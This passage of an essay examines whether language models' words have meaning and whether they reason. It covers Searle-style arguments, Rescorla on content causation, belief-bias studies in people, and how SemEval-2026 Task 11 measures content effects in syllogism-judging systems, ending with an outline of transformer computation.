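Rapaport uses "syntax" broadly, for all the properties of the marks in a system and the relations among them. Semantics concerns relations between two systems, the marks and the things they stand for. But a mind relates its internal symbol for the word "elephant" to other internal symbols that come from seeing elephants, and never compares the word with an elephant directly. If we treat all these symbols as one system, the relations between words and what they stand for become relations among marks in that system. These relations are syntactic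 in Rapaport's sense, so he concludes that manipulating symbols can be enough for understanding a language.

One of his examples helps show how relations among marks can suggest a meaning. He describes a system with the marks F1 and F3, without saying what they mean, and lists rules for them. From A, one may write F1(A, B). From F3(A, B) and A, one may write B. The first rule is addition and the second is detachment, so a reader can guess that F1 means "or" and F3 means "if".

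Words such as "west" are harder to explain. Suppose a system stores that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton, that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and so on for every town in the country. If we swap the marks for "west" and "east" throughout, each is still the reverse of the other, so nothing in the list shows which mark means which direction. Rapaport can add internal symbols produced by perception, such as a record of where the sun came up. That record would distinguish the directions, but only because it is connected to the sun. So his view explains how a system could use meaning with only internal symbols, but a causal theory still seems to be needed to explain why those symbols are about this world and not a mirror image of it.

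### Whether a chatbot's words mean anything

A language model trained only on text resembles Searle in the room, because it learns which marks go with which. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that such a model's output has no literal meaning. They hold that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions.

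Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first of these claims with a story about a woman called Sita. She sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that she has said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though another interpretation was more natural. They extend the point to all words, because any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. The intention need not be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to speak.

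They then give several reasons to think a language model has nothing like this. It breaks text into tokens, which are common strings of characters that are often not units of meaning. It represents "bat" by the same list of numbers in both senses. Its training rewards it only for predicting tokens. The same type of network can learn from brain scans or protein structures, so they argue that a language model cannot detect that its data are language.

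The point about "bat" is true only of the model's first step. Later layers recalculate the numbers for each token using the surrounding text, so "bat" in a passage about caves ends up with different numbers from "bat" in a passage about cricket. These different sets of numbers could serve the same function as Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument covers only training on text, but many current models also learn from images.

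Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defended the opposite view in 2024. In a version of their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. She had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, since the proof was Gödel's. Yet she has said something about Peano, because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can refer to Peano in the same way, since the words in its training text also have a history of meaningful use.

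Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker must intend to go on using the name as others do. They quote Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not kept its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention would have to be very slight, since most speakers could not describe it, and that they know of no clear argument that models lack it. Training does keep a model's use of "Peano" close to people's, and the model rarely applies the name to something else. It is hard to say whether this amounts to a slight intention or only has the same effect as one, and the dispute partly depends on how much we require of Lucy.

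Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that some words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. On this view, a model means *and* by the logical word "and" if it infers "A" from "A and B", and "A and B" from "A" and "B" together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have the same structure. They conclude that "and" joins claims only if the expressions on either side already make claims. This is reasonable, but it makes the meaning of "and" depend on whether words such as "elephant" have meaning for the model, so "and" cannot be used to settle that question.

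Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier intends nothing, and a model's sentences might likewise derive their meaning from the text it learned from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If all the statistics of the text stayed the same, the model would learn the same weights and produce the same output. They infer that the model responds to statistics and not to whether its words can be understood.

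English* is hard to imagine in detail because what people write depends on what their words mean. If "elephant" meant *teacup*, people would stop writing that elephants eat grass. The thought experiment stipulates that they would not. A similar stipulation would make the same argument apply to people. If we hold everything in Sita's head fixed and change only what her words refer to, she will still say the same thing.

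Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. They say readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. On that view, a model's argument becomes good or bad only when somebody reads it as English. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the argument is already good or bad before anyone reads it. Neither view implies that the model understands the argument, since a machine can produce meaningful text without understanding it, as a photocopier does when it copies *Silent Spring*.

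### Dretske's dog

Even if a machine's symbols have original meaning, that meaning might not affect what the machine does. When a soprano's high note breaks a glass, the words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Dretske raises this worry in his lecture, and Beckermann (1989) quotes it at length in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*.

Dretske's example is a police dog that has learned to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in someone's luggage. A state in the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is present, and so in one sense means that marijuana is present. This state makes the tail move, but Dretske writes that "it isn't this content that wags the tail". He says that when he smells marijuana himself and wags his finger, the meaning of his internal state does produce the movement. He thinks machines are like the dog in this respect.

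He did not regard this influence of meaning as mysterious. The difference in weight between a basketball and a bowling ball is abstract, but it can make a balance tip. Similarly, a person who has often heard the doorbell ring when someone was at the door comes to react differently to the sound. The connection between bell and visitor gives the sound its meaning and has also changed what the person does.

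Beckermann replies that this would apply to dogs too. A dog called Hasso learns that a bell means there is food in the kitchen, and runs there whenever it rings. If the bell's meaning makes the person in Dretske's example act, it also makes Hasso act. But suppose Hasso's owner decides to ring the bell only when it is raining. The meaning of the sound has changed, yet Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann concludes that Hasso's behaviour depends on the meaning he associates with the bell, not the meaning it has. Likewise, nobody reacts to every sign that means *fire*, because that would require knowing the word in every language.

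Dretske could answer that the bell's old meaning explains why Hasso runs, because it is the reason he acquired the habit. This seems right, but the same reasoning would apply to machines that learn. If a robot's training links a signal to an action because the signal used to go with elephants, that connection helps to explain what the robot does. The zoo's computer does not qualify, since the facts about elephants influenced its programmer and not the computer.

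### Fodor, Stich and Dietrich

Fodor's formality condition makes the soprano problem general. If every step of a computation responds only to the form of symbols, their content does not seem to affect what happens next. Fodor nevertheless wanted psychologists to explain behaviour by what people believe and desire. The philosopher Stephen Stich proposed in 1983 that they should stop. Dietrich (1989), in *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*, sets out two of his reasons:

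- We decide what others believe by comparing them with ourselves. This works badly for young children, people who have had strokes, and anyone else who differs greatly from us, so it is a poor basis for a science.
- Suppose someone made an exact duplicate of you yesterday. You can think about your great-grandmother, but your duplicate has never had any connection with her, so its corresponding thoughts do not refer to her. Yet it will behave just as you would. Stich concludes that reference makes no difference that psychologists need to explain.

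Dietrich answers that we cannot say what a system computes without giving its states a content. He imagines an unfamiliar calculator that does nothing when someone enters "2 + 2" but produces 4 for "2 2 +". Entering "1 2 3 4 +" produces 7, and "1 2 + 3 + 4 +" produces 10. The best explanation is that the calculator stores numbers in a stack. Each new number goes on top, and "+" removes the top two and puts back their sum, which is why "1 2 3 4 +" adds only 3 and 4. This explanation treats the calculator's states as standing for numbers, and without that interpretation we would have only a list of voltages.

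This shows that engineers need to interpret the calculator, not that the interpretation makes any difference to it. Dietrich accepts that people who had never heard of addition would explain the calculator differently. In *Computational models*, Egan (2010) treats content as a gloss on the computational description of a process, a view that seems to fit the calculator better.

Dietrich also gives an argument that does not depend on the observer. A computer running the programming language Lisp receives the expression (+ x 1). It looks up the value stored for *x*, finds "6", and returns "7". If *x* had no value, the computer could not carry out the instruction, so Dietrich says that *x* has a meaning for the machine. He admits that this meaning is the expression "6" and not the number six. The machine has followed a link from one mark to another, which is still far from connecting a symbol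 to things in the world, such as elephants. Rapaport would call this link semantics, but Searle would not.

### Rescorla's argument

Rescorla goes further than Dietrich. In an interview with 3:16, he called the idea that computation is sensitive to syntax but not to semantics an "ungrounded philosophical dogma". *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (Rescorla 2012) relies on an interventionist theory of causes, in which one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first is a way of changing the second. Heating the gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, so temperature is relevant to pressure. Moving a lamp changes the length of a flagpole's shadow but not the height of the pole, so the shadow is not relevant to the height.

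He applies this test to content in two cases:

1. If a machine's symbols have only derived meaning, we can change their content by reinterpreting them. As with the swap of "or" and "and", the zoo's computer would go on printing the same marks, so their content is not causally relevant.
2. If a system has original meaning, its content depends partly on how its states work together and on its dealings with the world. Someone who wants water goes to the sink. To make that person want orange juice instead, we would have to replace a representation of water with a representation of orange juice, and the person would then do something different. This content is causally relevant.

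Rescorla puts ordinary digital computers in the first group, though he leaves open whether a very sophisticated robot might belong in the second. He also rejects Fodor's view that mental symbols are pieces of syntax that happen to acquire a meaning. He thinks a representation of water may be the representation it is partly because it represents water.

One can object that changing the content of the desire from water to orange juice also changed a physical state of the brain, and that this physical state was enough to send the person to the fridge. A fair test would change the content and keep the physical state the same. Stich's duplicate is such a test. Its thoughts refer to different things than yours do, but it behaves the same way. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim generalized the objection in his exclusion argument. If a physical state is already a sufficient cause of a movement, content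 seems to play no part in causing it.

An interventionist can answer that the test is unfair. Nobody can change a gas's temperature while holding the motion of all its molecules fixed, so a test that required this would make temperature irrelevant to everything, even though it is relevant to pressure. This is a good answer for the part of a thought's content that depends on what is going on inside the thinker, but it is less good for the part that depends on a great-grandmother, because that part can vary while everything inside stays the same. Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, find it intuitive that some content is of the first kind and would stay with us whatever our surroundings were.

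Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, argue that even if computation is insensitive to content, it does not follow that content is irrelevant, because one physical state can realise several formal structures at once. Shagrir's circuit, for example, works equally well as "and" or as "or". In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Shagrir attributes to Tyler Burge the related view that a change in content can change which computation a system performs.

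### The same problem in people

Kim's argument applies to people as well as computers. Nadia fetches the second lock because she believes that Fred is an elephant or an aardvark. But if the firing of her neurons was enough to move her muscles, the content of her belief seems to play no part in explaining what she did. *How Does Mind Matter?* calls this the content causation problem and treats it as a puzzle about how human thoughts can affect behaviour.

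So a critic cannot use the objection to Rescorla to show that people reason and machines do not. If a sufficient physical cause leaves content with no effect, the content of Nadia's beliefs has no effect either. Anyone who still says she reasons has accepted that reasoning does not need content to have an effect of its own. If content can matter alongside a physical cause, it can matter in a machine too, provided the machine's states have original meaning. Rescorla's two cases differ in where the meaning comes from, not in whether the system has a complete physical explanation.

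### What original meaning would add to inference

A hypothetical robot zookeeper has learned to recognise elephants with a camera. It double-locks their pens and has learned to expect them to eat, among other things. One evening it mistakes a fibreglass elephant for a real one and gives it hay. When the hay is still untouched the next morning, the robot stops treating the object as an elephant and no longer locks it in. The robot's internal state for *elephant* is connected to elephants, can be mistaken, and affects what the robot does. If the robot infers "this is an animal" from "this is an elephant", the inference is about elephants even if nobody interprets the robot's symbols.

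This would weaken the third premise of the argument against machines. The robot would respond to more than the form of its symbols, in the sense in which Nadia responds to more than the chemistry of her neurons. It would also come close to meeting Smithies's standard for inference, unless the content has to be accessible to consciousness, as he suggests it may. Boghossian asks for more, since the robot would have to take one claim to support the other, and it might think about elephants without ever considering whether one claim supports another. Searle would still say that the robot has no thoughts unless its hardware can do what neurons do.

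A state that means *elephant* is also not enough for some kinds of inference. Rescorla points out that someone who infers "p" from "p and q" relies on how the premise combines two claims. A map in the robot's memory might show where Fred is, and the robot could use it with the rules of probability to work out where he is likely to go next. But a map has no "or", so to conclude that Fred is an elephant or an aardvark, the robot would also need representations with a logical structure, and steps that depend on that structure regardless of which animals are involved.

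## Experiments that set form against content in people and language models

A reasoner whose steps depend only on logical structure should judge two arguments of the same form alike, whatever they are about, but people often don't. Psychologists have shown this with arguments in which logic and common knowledge support different answers, and computer scientists have since given language models the same kind of test.

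### Belief bias

Most of these experiments use syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories. A syllogism can be valid or invalid, and its conclusion can be believable or unbelievable, so there are four kinds. Someone who judged by form alone would accept exactly the valid ones, while someone who judged by belief alone would accept all the believable ones.

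Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, made all four kinds from the same few words. One set, slightly shortened, is about smoking:

| Kind | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. |
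| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. |

The invalid, believable argument fails because its premises could be true while its conclusion is false. This would happen if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things and cheap cigarettes were not addictive. Other volunteers had rated the conclusions for believability from 1 to 7, giving "some addictive things are not cigarettes" an average of 6.25 and "some cigarettes are not addictive" an average of 2.81.

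Some psychologists had suspected that people seem biased only because they misread the premises. For example, a person might take "all A are B" to mean that all B are also A. Evans and his co-authors therefore used only premises with "no" and "some", which mean the same when their terms are swapped. Every argument's conclusion had the form "some … are not …", so a preference for that wording could not favour one kind of argument over another.

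In the first experiment, 24 students read the arguments in short passages written like current affairs articles and said whether each conclusion followed. The second experiment had 64 students and the third had 32. The table gives the percentage of conclusions the students accepted.

| Kind of argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
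| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, the students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether the argument was valid or invalid. They accepted unbelievable conclusions 46 per cent of the time when the argument was valid and 8 per cent when it was invalid. Believability therefore raised acceptance by 46 points for valid arguments and by 84 points for invalid ones. The later experiments had the same pattern. In the third, the bias was still large even though the instructions stressed that students should say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically.

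The students also explained their answers. Those who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion tended to mention the premises, while those who rejected it more often brought in irrelevant facts. The students may have made up some of these explanations after deciding. In the third experiment everyone judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and students who accepted one were hardly more likely than the rest to accept the other, so the explanations don't divide the students into logical and illogical people.

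In the second experiment, six students accepted a conclusion that was invalid and unbelievable. All six referred to both premises, and none mentioned anything irrelevant. Evans and colleagues think these students ignored their beliefs and reasoned from the premises, but made a logical mistake.

Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, discuss two explanations for why logic affects people's judgments more when the conclusion is unbelievable. People may look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they disbelieve it. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The premises of the invalid arguments about smoking neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out, and a person who does not realise that this makes an argument invalid may judge it by belief instead.

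### The selection task

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised a different test with four cards, each of which has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is D and 7. A number other than 3 behind the D would break the rule, and so would a D behind the 7. Turning over the 3 is useless, because the rule allows any letter behind it. Most people choose D, but they choose 3 much more often than 7. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got the answer right less than half the time.

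In another version, each card stands for a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people correctly choose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Beer corresponds to D and 16 to 7, so a person who responded only to the form of the rule would find the two versions equally hard.

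However, the versions differ in more than familiarity. The rule about letters is a claim that the cards might prove false, while the rule about alcohol is a law, which remains a law even if a 16-year-old breaks it. Looking for offenders may therefore be a different task from testing a claim. Some psychologists have proposed that people evolved a special ability to reason about social rules. That could explain why the bar version is easier, but it doesn't explain why belief affects judgements about cigarettes.

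### Mental logic and mental models

Psychologists also disagree about how people get such problems right. Lance Rips defended the theory of mental logic in *The Psychology of Proof* (1994). The theory holds that people represent the logical form of sentences and apply rules of inference to it, much as R*a* was derived in the small formal system. According to this theory, people make mistakes when a proof takes too many steps or when they fail to find the right rule.

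Rips's rules include detachment, so people can easily infer "there is a 3" from "if there is a D, there is a 3" and "there is a D". No single rule lets them infer "there is no D" from the same conditional and "there is no 3". They have to suppose that there is a D, infer that there is a 3, notice the contradiction and withdraw the supposition. This fits the results with letters and numbers, because choosing D takes one use of detachment, while choosing 7 takes the longer series of steps.

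Philip Johnson-Laird set out a rival theory in his 1983 book *Mental Models*. He thought that people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and see what else is true in it. They then look for another situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. If they find none, they judge the argument valid. Because it is hard to keep several situations in mind at once, they sometimes stop looking too soon and make mistakes.

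Suppose someone is judging the invalid argument which concludes that some addictive things are not cigarettes. She might picture some expensive drugs that are addictive and some cheap cigarettes that are not, which makes the conclusion true. To reject the argument, she has to think of the situation in which expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things, but she has little reason to keep looking because she already believes the conclusion. She would look harder for a counterexample if she disbelieved it. The theory can therefore explain why belief made such a difference to how people judged the invalid arguments.

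This explanation works less well for valid arguments. A valid argument has no counterexamples, yet in each experiment at least a third of the students rejected valid conclusions that they found unbelievable. Evans and colleagues concluded that people also judge directly whether the conclusion is true, without deriving anything from the premises. None of the theories they considered, including an early version of Johnson-Laird's, allowed for this.

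The bar problem is harder for mental logic to explain. The rule about alcohol has the same form as the rule about letters, so Rips's theory has to add that people use what they know as extra premises, or that they interpret the two rules differently. On Johnson-Laird's theory, knowing about bars brings to mind the case to check, the under-age drinker. Other psychologists think people treat many of these problems as questions about probability, which is usually sensible in an uncertain world.

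More recent theories usually combine a belief-based process with a logic-based one. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses the time people spend inspecting arguments as evidence that the two processes run in parallel, and that people need extra time when the processes conflict.

The dispute between Rips and Johnson-Laird resembles the difference between proving a conclusion and searching for an interpretation that refutes it. A perfect proof-finder and a perfect searcher for counterexamples would give the same verdict on every syllogism, so psychologists have to compare the theories by the mistakes people make and how long they take. Reasoning with Johnson-Laird's mental models can be as formal as reasoning with Rips's mental logic, because a computer can search for counterexamples by arranging tokens and checking them against the premises, without knowing what the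 words mean. Johnson-Laird wrote programs that reason with models. So even if his theory is right about people, we can't infer from it what they have to understand in order to reason.

### The first tests of language models

In their 2022 work, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether language models have the same biases. They wrote new problems, so that the models could not have seen the answers in their training text, and also gave these problems to people. The models, which included Chinchilla, several versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old.

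Some problems were very easy. Given "if puddles are bigger than seas", the models and the people had to choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Nearly all the answers were right, although the right answer, "seas are smaller than puddles", contradicts common knowledge.

The people and all the models judged syllogisms more accurately when logic and belief agreed. For example, people often accept the argument "All students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays." They are much less likely to accept "All students read, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors." Both arguments are invalid and have the same form. Like people, GPT-3.5 and the larger versions of PaLM 2 were more sensitive to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. When the nouns were made-up words, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla called almost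 everything valid, so they showed little ability to judge form even without misleading content.

The selection task was harder. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, and most people did no better than chance. The slowest 15 per cent of people, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance when the rule was realistic but not when it was arbitrary. The models were generally more accurate than the people, and they too did better with realistic rules.

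On the easy comparisons and the syllogisms, the models were also more confident about problems that people answered quickly, even after allowing for the kind of problem and whether the answer was right. The gap between the probabilities a model gave its two most likely answers served as a rough measure of its confidence.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Models may have copied people's mistakes from their training text, or they may have learned to favor believable statements because most of what people write is believable. This tendency helps them predict text but causes errors in an experiment designed around exceptions. Lampinen and colleagues also reply to critics who doubted, because of such errors, that models were "actually reasoning". These critics assumed that real reasoning operates on symbols without any meaning, but the students in Plymouth were not reasoning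 by that standard either.

### How SemEval scores a content effect

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, devoted Task 11 to content effects in 2026. Teams had to build systems that judge whether a syllogism is valid, regardless of its subject. The task had four parts. The simplest used English syllogisms, another added irrelevant premises that the system had to ignore, and the other two repeated these tests in twelve languages. The organisers supplied 960 English examples for training.

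One of the examples is the argument that not all canines are fish, and no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If we replace "canine" with "snake", the premises are still true but the conclusion is false. A system that answers "valid" has probably been misled by the fact that canines are mammals.

To calculate the content effect, the organisers find a system's accuracy on each of the four kinds of argument. They then make four comparisons:

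- valid with invalid arguments, among the believable ones
- valid with invalid arguments, among the unbelievable ones
- believable with unbelievable arguments, among the valid ones
- believable with unbelievable arguments, among the invalid ones

The content effect, CE, is the average size of these four differences, in percentage points. It is zero if the system is equally accurate on all four kinds.

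In the first experiment in Plymouth, for example, the students were right about 92 per cent of the valid, believable arguments, 46 per cent of the valid, unbelievable ones and 92 per cent of the invalid, unbelievable ones. They accepted 92 per cent of the invalid, believable arguments, so they were right about only 8 per cent of those. The four differences are 84, 46, 46 and 84, and their mean, 65, is the content effect. The students' average accuracy was 59.5 per cent.

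The competition combines accuracy and content effect into one score:

Score = Acc / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report an accuracy of 95.29 and a content effect of 3.21 on the simplest part. The logarithm of 1 + 3.21 is about 1.44, so the score is 95.29 divided by 1 + 1.44, or about 39.1. The official score of 39.08 ranked 19th out of 35. The students would have scored about 11.5, though they had to find the premises inside longer passages.

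A perfect system scores 100. The test had only 191 arguments, about 48 of each kind, so a single wrong answer leaves accuracy at 99.48 per cent but produces a content effect of about one point, which lowers the score to about 58.

Kartáč and colleagues therefore asked how large a content effect an unbiased system would have by luck. They simulated systems that were equally likely to be right about every kind of argument. Even these systems make a few more mistakes on one kind than on another, so they nearly always have some content effect. If *a* is the chance of a right answer and *N* is the number of arguments of each kind, the expected effect is roughly

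200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*))

This comes to about 2.3 for a system that is right 98 per cent of the time, with 48 arguments of each kind. For a system as accurate as theirs, it is about 3.4, slightly more than the 3.21 they got. Only four submissions had a content effect too large for chance to explain. Most of the ranking below the perfect scores is therefore weak evidence of which systems were biased.

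Another weakness of the measure is that it counts some errors that have nothing to do with belief. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, tested a system in which a language model translated each argument into logic and the program Z3 checked whether the argument was valid.

| Kind of argument | Percentage right |
| --- | --- |
| Valid, believable | 50.5 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 53.9 |
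| Invalid, believable | 98.0 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 97.2 |

Believability made almost no difference, but the content effect still averaged 26.28 over five rounds of testing because the system labeled too many arguments invalid. A mistranslation usually makes a valid argument invalid but rarely makes an invalid one valid. For example, the model sometimes translated "there are no humans that are not made of glass" as "no humans are made of glass", and Z3 then correctly evaluated the mistranslated argument instead of the original.

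### Giving the logic to a prover

Kartáč and his co-authors used Qwen3, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, to translate the sentences of an argument one at a time into first-order logic. Prover9, a program that searches for proofs, then checked whether the conclusion followed. They used 500 of the training examples to compare this method with other ways of using the same model.

| Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
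| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 judges the English argument | 84.17 | 14.67 |
| Qwen3 translates the argument, then judges the formulas | 79.22 | 20.21 |
| Qwen3 translates the argument, then Prover9 judges the formulas | 95.83 | 2.28 |

With 125 arguments of each kind, an unbiased system that was right 84 per cent of the time would show an average content effect of less than 4 by chance. So the effect of 14.67 when Qwen3 judged the arguments itself was too large to be just luck. With the prover, the effect was about what chance would produce.

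Translating the argument into logic did not by itself remove the effect. Qwen3 did worse with formulas than with English, perhaps partly because the formulas still contained ordinary words, such as *computer*(*x*), which could trigger associations the model had learned about computers. Prover9 treats the same word only as a label to match against other labels.

The prover still depends on the translation. In one argument, the premises stated that no computer is a tablet and that all tablets are electronic devices. It follows that some electronic devices are not computers. Qwen3 translated "not computers" in the conclusion as a new label, *noncomputer*, instead of negating the existing label, *computer*. Nothing in the translation connected the two labels, so Prover9 could not prove the conclusion.

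Akinfaderin and Diallo used the solver more cautiously. They had five combinations of models and instructions vote on each argument, and let Z3 decide only when the vote was three to two, which happened in 76 of the 960 training examples. Z3's answer differed from the majority's in 30 of these cases and was correct in 19 of them. Accuracy rose from 93.4 to 94.3 per cent, and the content effect fell from 3.39 to 2.85.

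Training can also reduce a model's dependence on content. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on arguments in which placeholders replaced the real nouns. The model scored 96.34 per cent with a content effect of 2.15, without using a prover.

### A perfect score from a table

A table of the valid forms is enough to check a syllogism, without a prover. Each of the three sentences can take one of four forms: "all … are …", "no … are …", "some … are …" or "some … are not …". That makes 64 combinations. The category that appears in both premises can be the subject or the predicate of each, which gives four arrangements and 256 forms in all. Only 24 of them are valid.

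Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, built a system that used pattern-matching rules and a language model to find the form of each argument, then looked up that form in a table of 24. They report a perfect score of 100 on the English syllogisms. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also scored 100 with a table of the same 24 forms, so the result is not unique to one team's system.

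The valid, believable argument about smoking shows how the table works. Its sentences have the forms "no", "some" and "some … are not", and the shared category, cheap things, comes at the end of both premises. This form is in the table, so the system answers "valid". In the invalid, believable argument, the categories in the conclusion are reversed. The table puts the premise containing the conclusion's last category first, so the order becomes "some", "no" and "some … are not". This form is not in the table, so the system answers "invalid" without having to construct a counterexample.

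Somebody had to think about meanings to draw up the table, as with the rules of a formal system. They also had to assume that every category has members. In traditional logic, "every bike is a vehicle" implies that some vehicles are bikes. First-order logic does not allow this inference, because its version of the premise would be true even if there were no bikes. Nine of the 24 forms depend on the assumption, and teams that used a prover had to add it to their formulas.

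The difficult part of using the table is recognising the form of ordinary sentences. The organisers wrote "it is certain that no fish belong to the class of mammals", and the system has to reduce this to "no fish are mammals". The problem is worse in other languages. One English argument said that some dogs are not poodles and every dog is a canine, so some canines are not poodles. The French version used *chien* for both "dog" and "canine", so the second premise stated that every dog is a dog, and the conclusion repeated the first premise. The argument was still valid, but the program run by Muhamad and colleagues rejected it because it found two categories instead of three.

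They also asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the English arguments directly. It was right 98.43 per cent of the time, with a content effect of 2.13. The formula for luck gives about 2.0 for a system of that accuracy, so this result shows no sign of belief bias. The models that proved new theorems later in 2026 are even stronger, and simple English syllogisms are probably too easy to reveal much about them.

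One of the answers counted against Gemini was correct. Gemini accepted the argument that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. Muhamad and colleagues attribute this answer to the plausible conclusion. But the conclusion follows from the second premise if bikes exist, which the competition's own assumption implies. The official answer was "invalid" because the argument mentions bikes in all three sentences, so it lacks the structure of a syllogism. Kartáč and colleagues describe an argument about birds with the same problem. They also found that ten of their system's 21 apparent errors on the training examples were due to wrong official answers.

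At least nine teams scored perfectly on the English syllogisms, and one of them used neither a table nor a prover. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small language model to sort arguments into valid and invalid. They generated more than 20,000 examples from the 256 forms, some with gibberish in place of nouns. The model scored 100 even without the extra training steps they had designed to reduce bias. This result shows that a network can learn to ignore the nouns in a narrow class of arguments, but not whether it would do so in kinds of argument it wasn't trained on.

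### Content effects and understanding

A table shows no content effect because it contains no content, and nobody would say that it understands the premises or even the word "some". A logician who understands every word of a syllogism but sets her beliefs aside may also show no content effect. The absence of the effect therefore does not distinguish a reasoner who understands the argument from a system that understands nothing.

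A system can show an effect of content and still be reasoning. The Plymouth students accepted unbelievable conclusions several times more often when they were valid than when they were invalid, so they must have been responding to logic as well as to belief. If the same mixture proved that a language model only imitates reasoning, it would prove the same about the students.

The students' bias may also come from a habit that is useful elsewhere. As Harman's example of Mary and the teacup showed, giving up a premise can be wiser than accepting what follows from it. Someone who hears an argument that some cigarettes are not addictive has good reason to suspect that a premise is false. The students were still wrong to reject a valid conclusion, because the experimenters had told them to treat the premises as true. But we might expect this mistake from people who usually reason to find out what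 is true, and a table could not make it for that reason.

Content effects are only indirect evidence about what drives the process. If a model changes its verdict when only the nouns change, its steps are probably content-specific to some extent, in Shea's sense. If its verdict stays the same, the model may be applying a general procedure, or it may have learned each answer separately. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell these apart, and they have begun to trace the circuits through which belief affects its verdicts.

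## How language models carry out inferences

Suppose a language model receives the text "All elephants are animals. Fred is an elephant. Therefore Fred is an" and has to supply the next word. It works in four stages:

1. The program splits the text into tokens. It gives each one a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, and adds information about the token's position.
2. The vectors pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small network then recalculates the vector at each position separately.
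3. From the final vector at the last position, the program calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.
4. It chooses a token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. Then it adds the token to the text and starts again.

An attention head compares positions. For each one, it calculates three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To score an earlier position, it multiplies the current position's query by that position's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so if two positions score 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Finally, it multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds up the results. A head can therefore bring information from an earlier mention of "elephant" to a later one if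 the later mention's query matches the earlier mention's key.

The same formula turns the final scores into probabilities. If the only candidates were "animal", "elephant" and "aardvark", with scores of 5, 3 and 0, their probabilities would be 87.6, 11.8 and 0.6 per cent.

All of this is arithmetic, and the program does it the same way whatever the text is about. In that respect a language model follows formal rules as strictly as the machine that derived R*a*. But this does not show whether the model applies any rule of logic. The arithmetic could carry out a general procedure for syllogisms, or it could only make the model likely to write "animal" after "elephant".

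### Content-specific and non-content-specific steps

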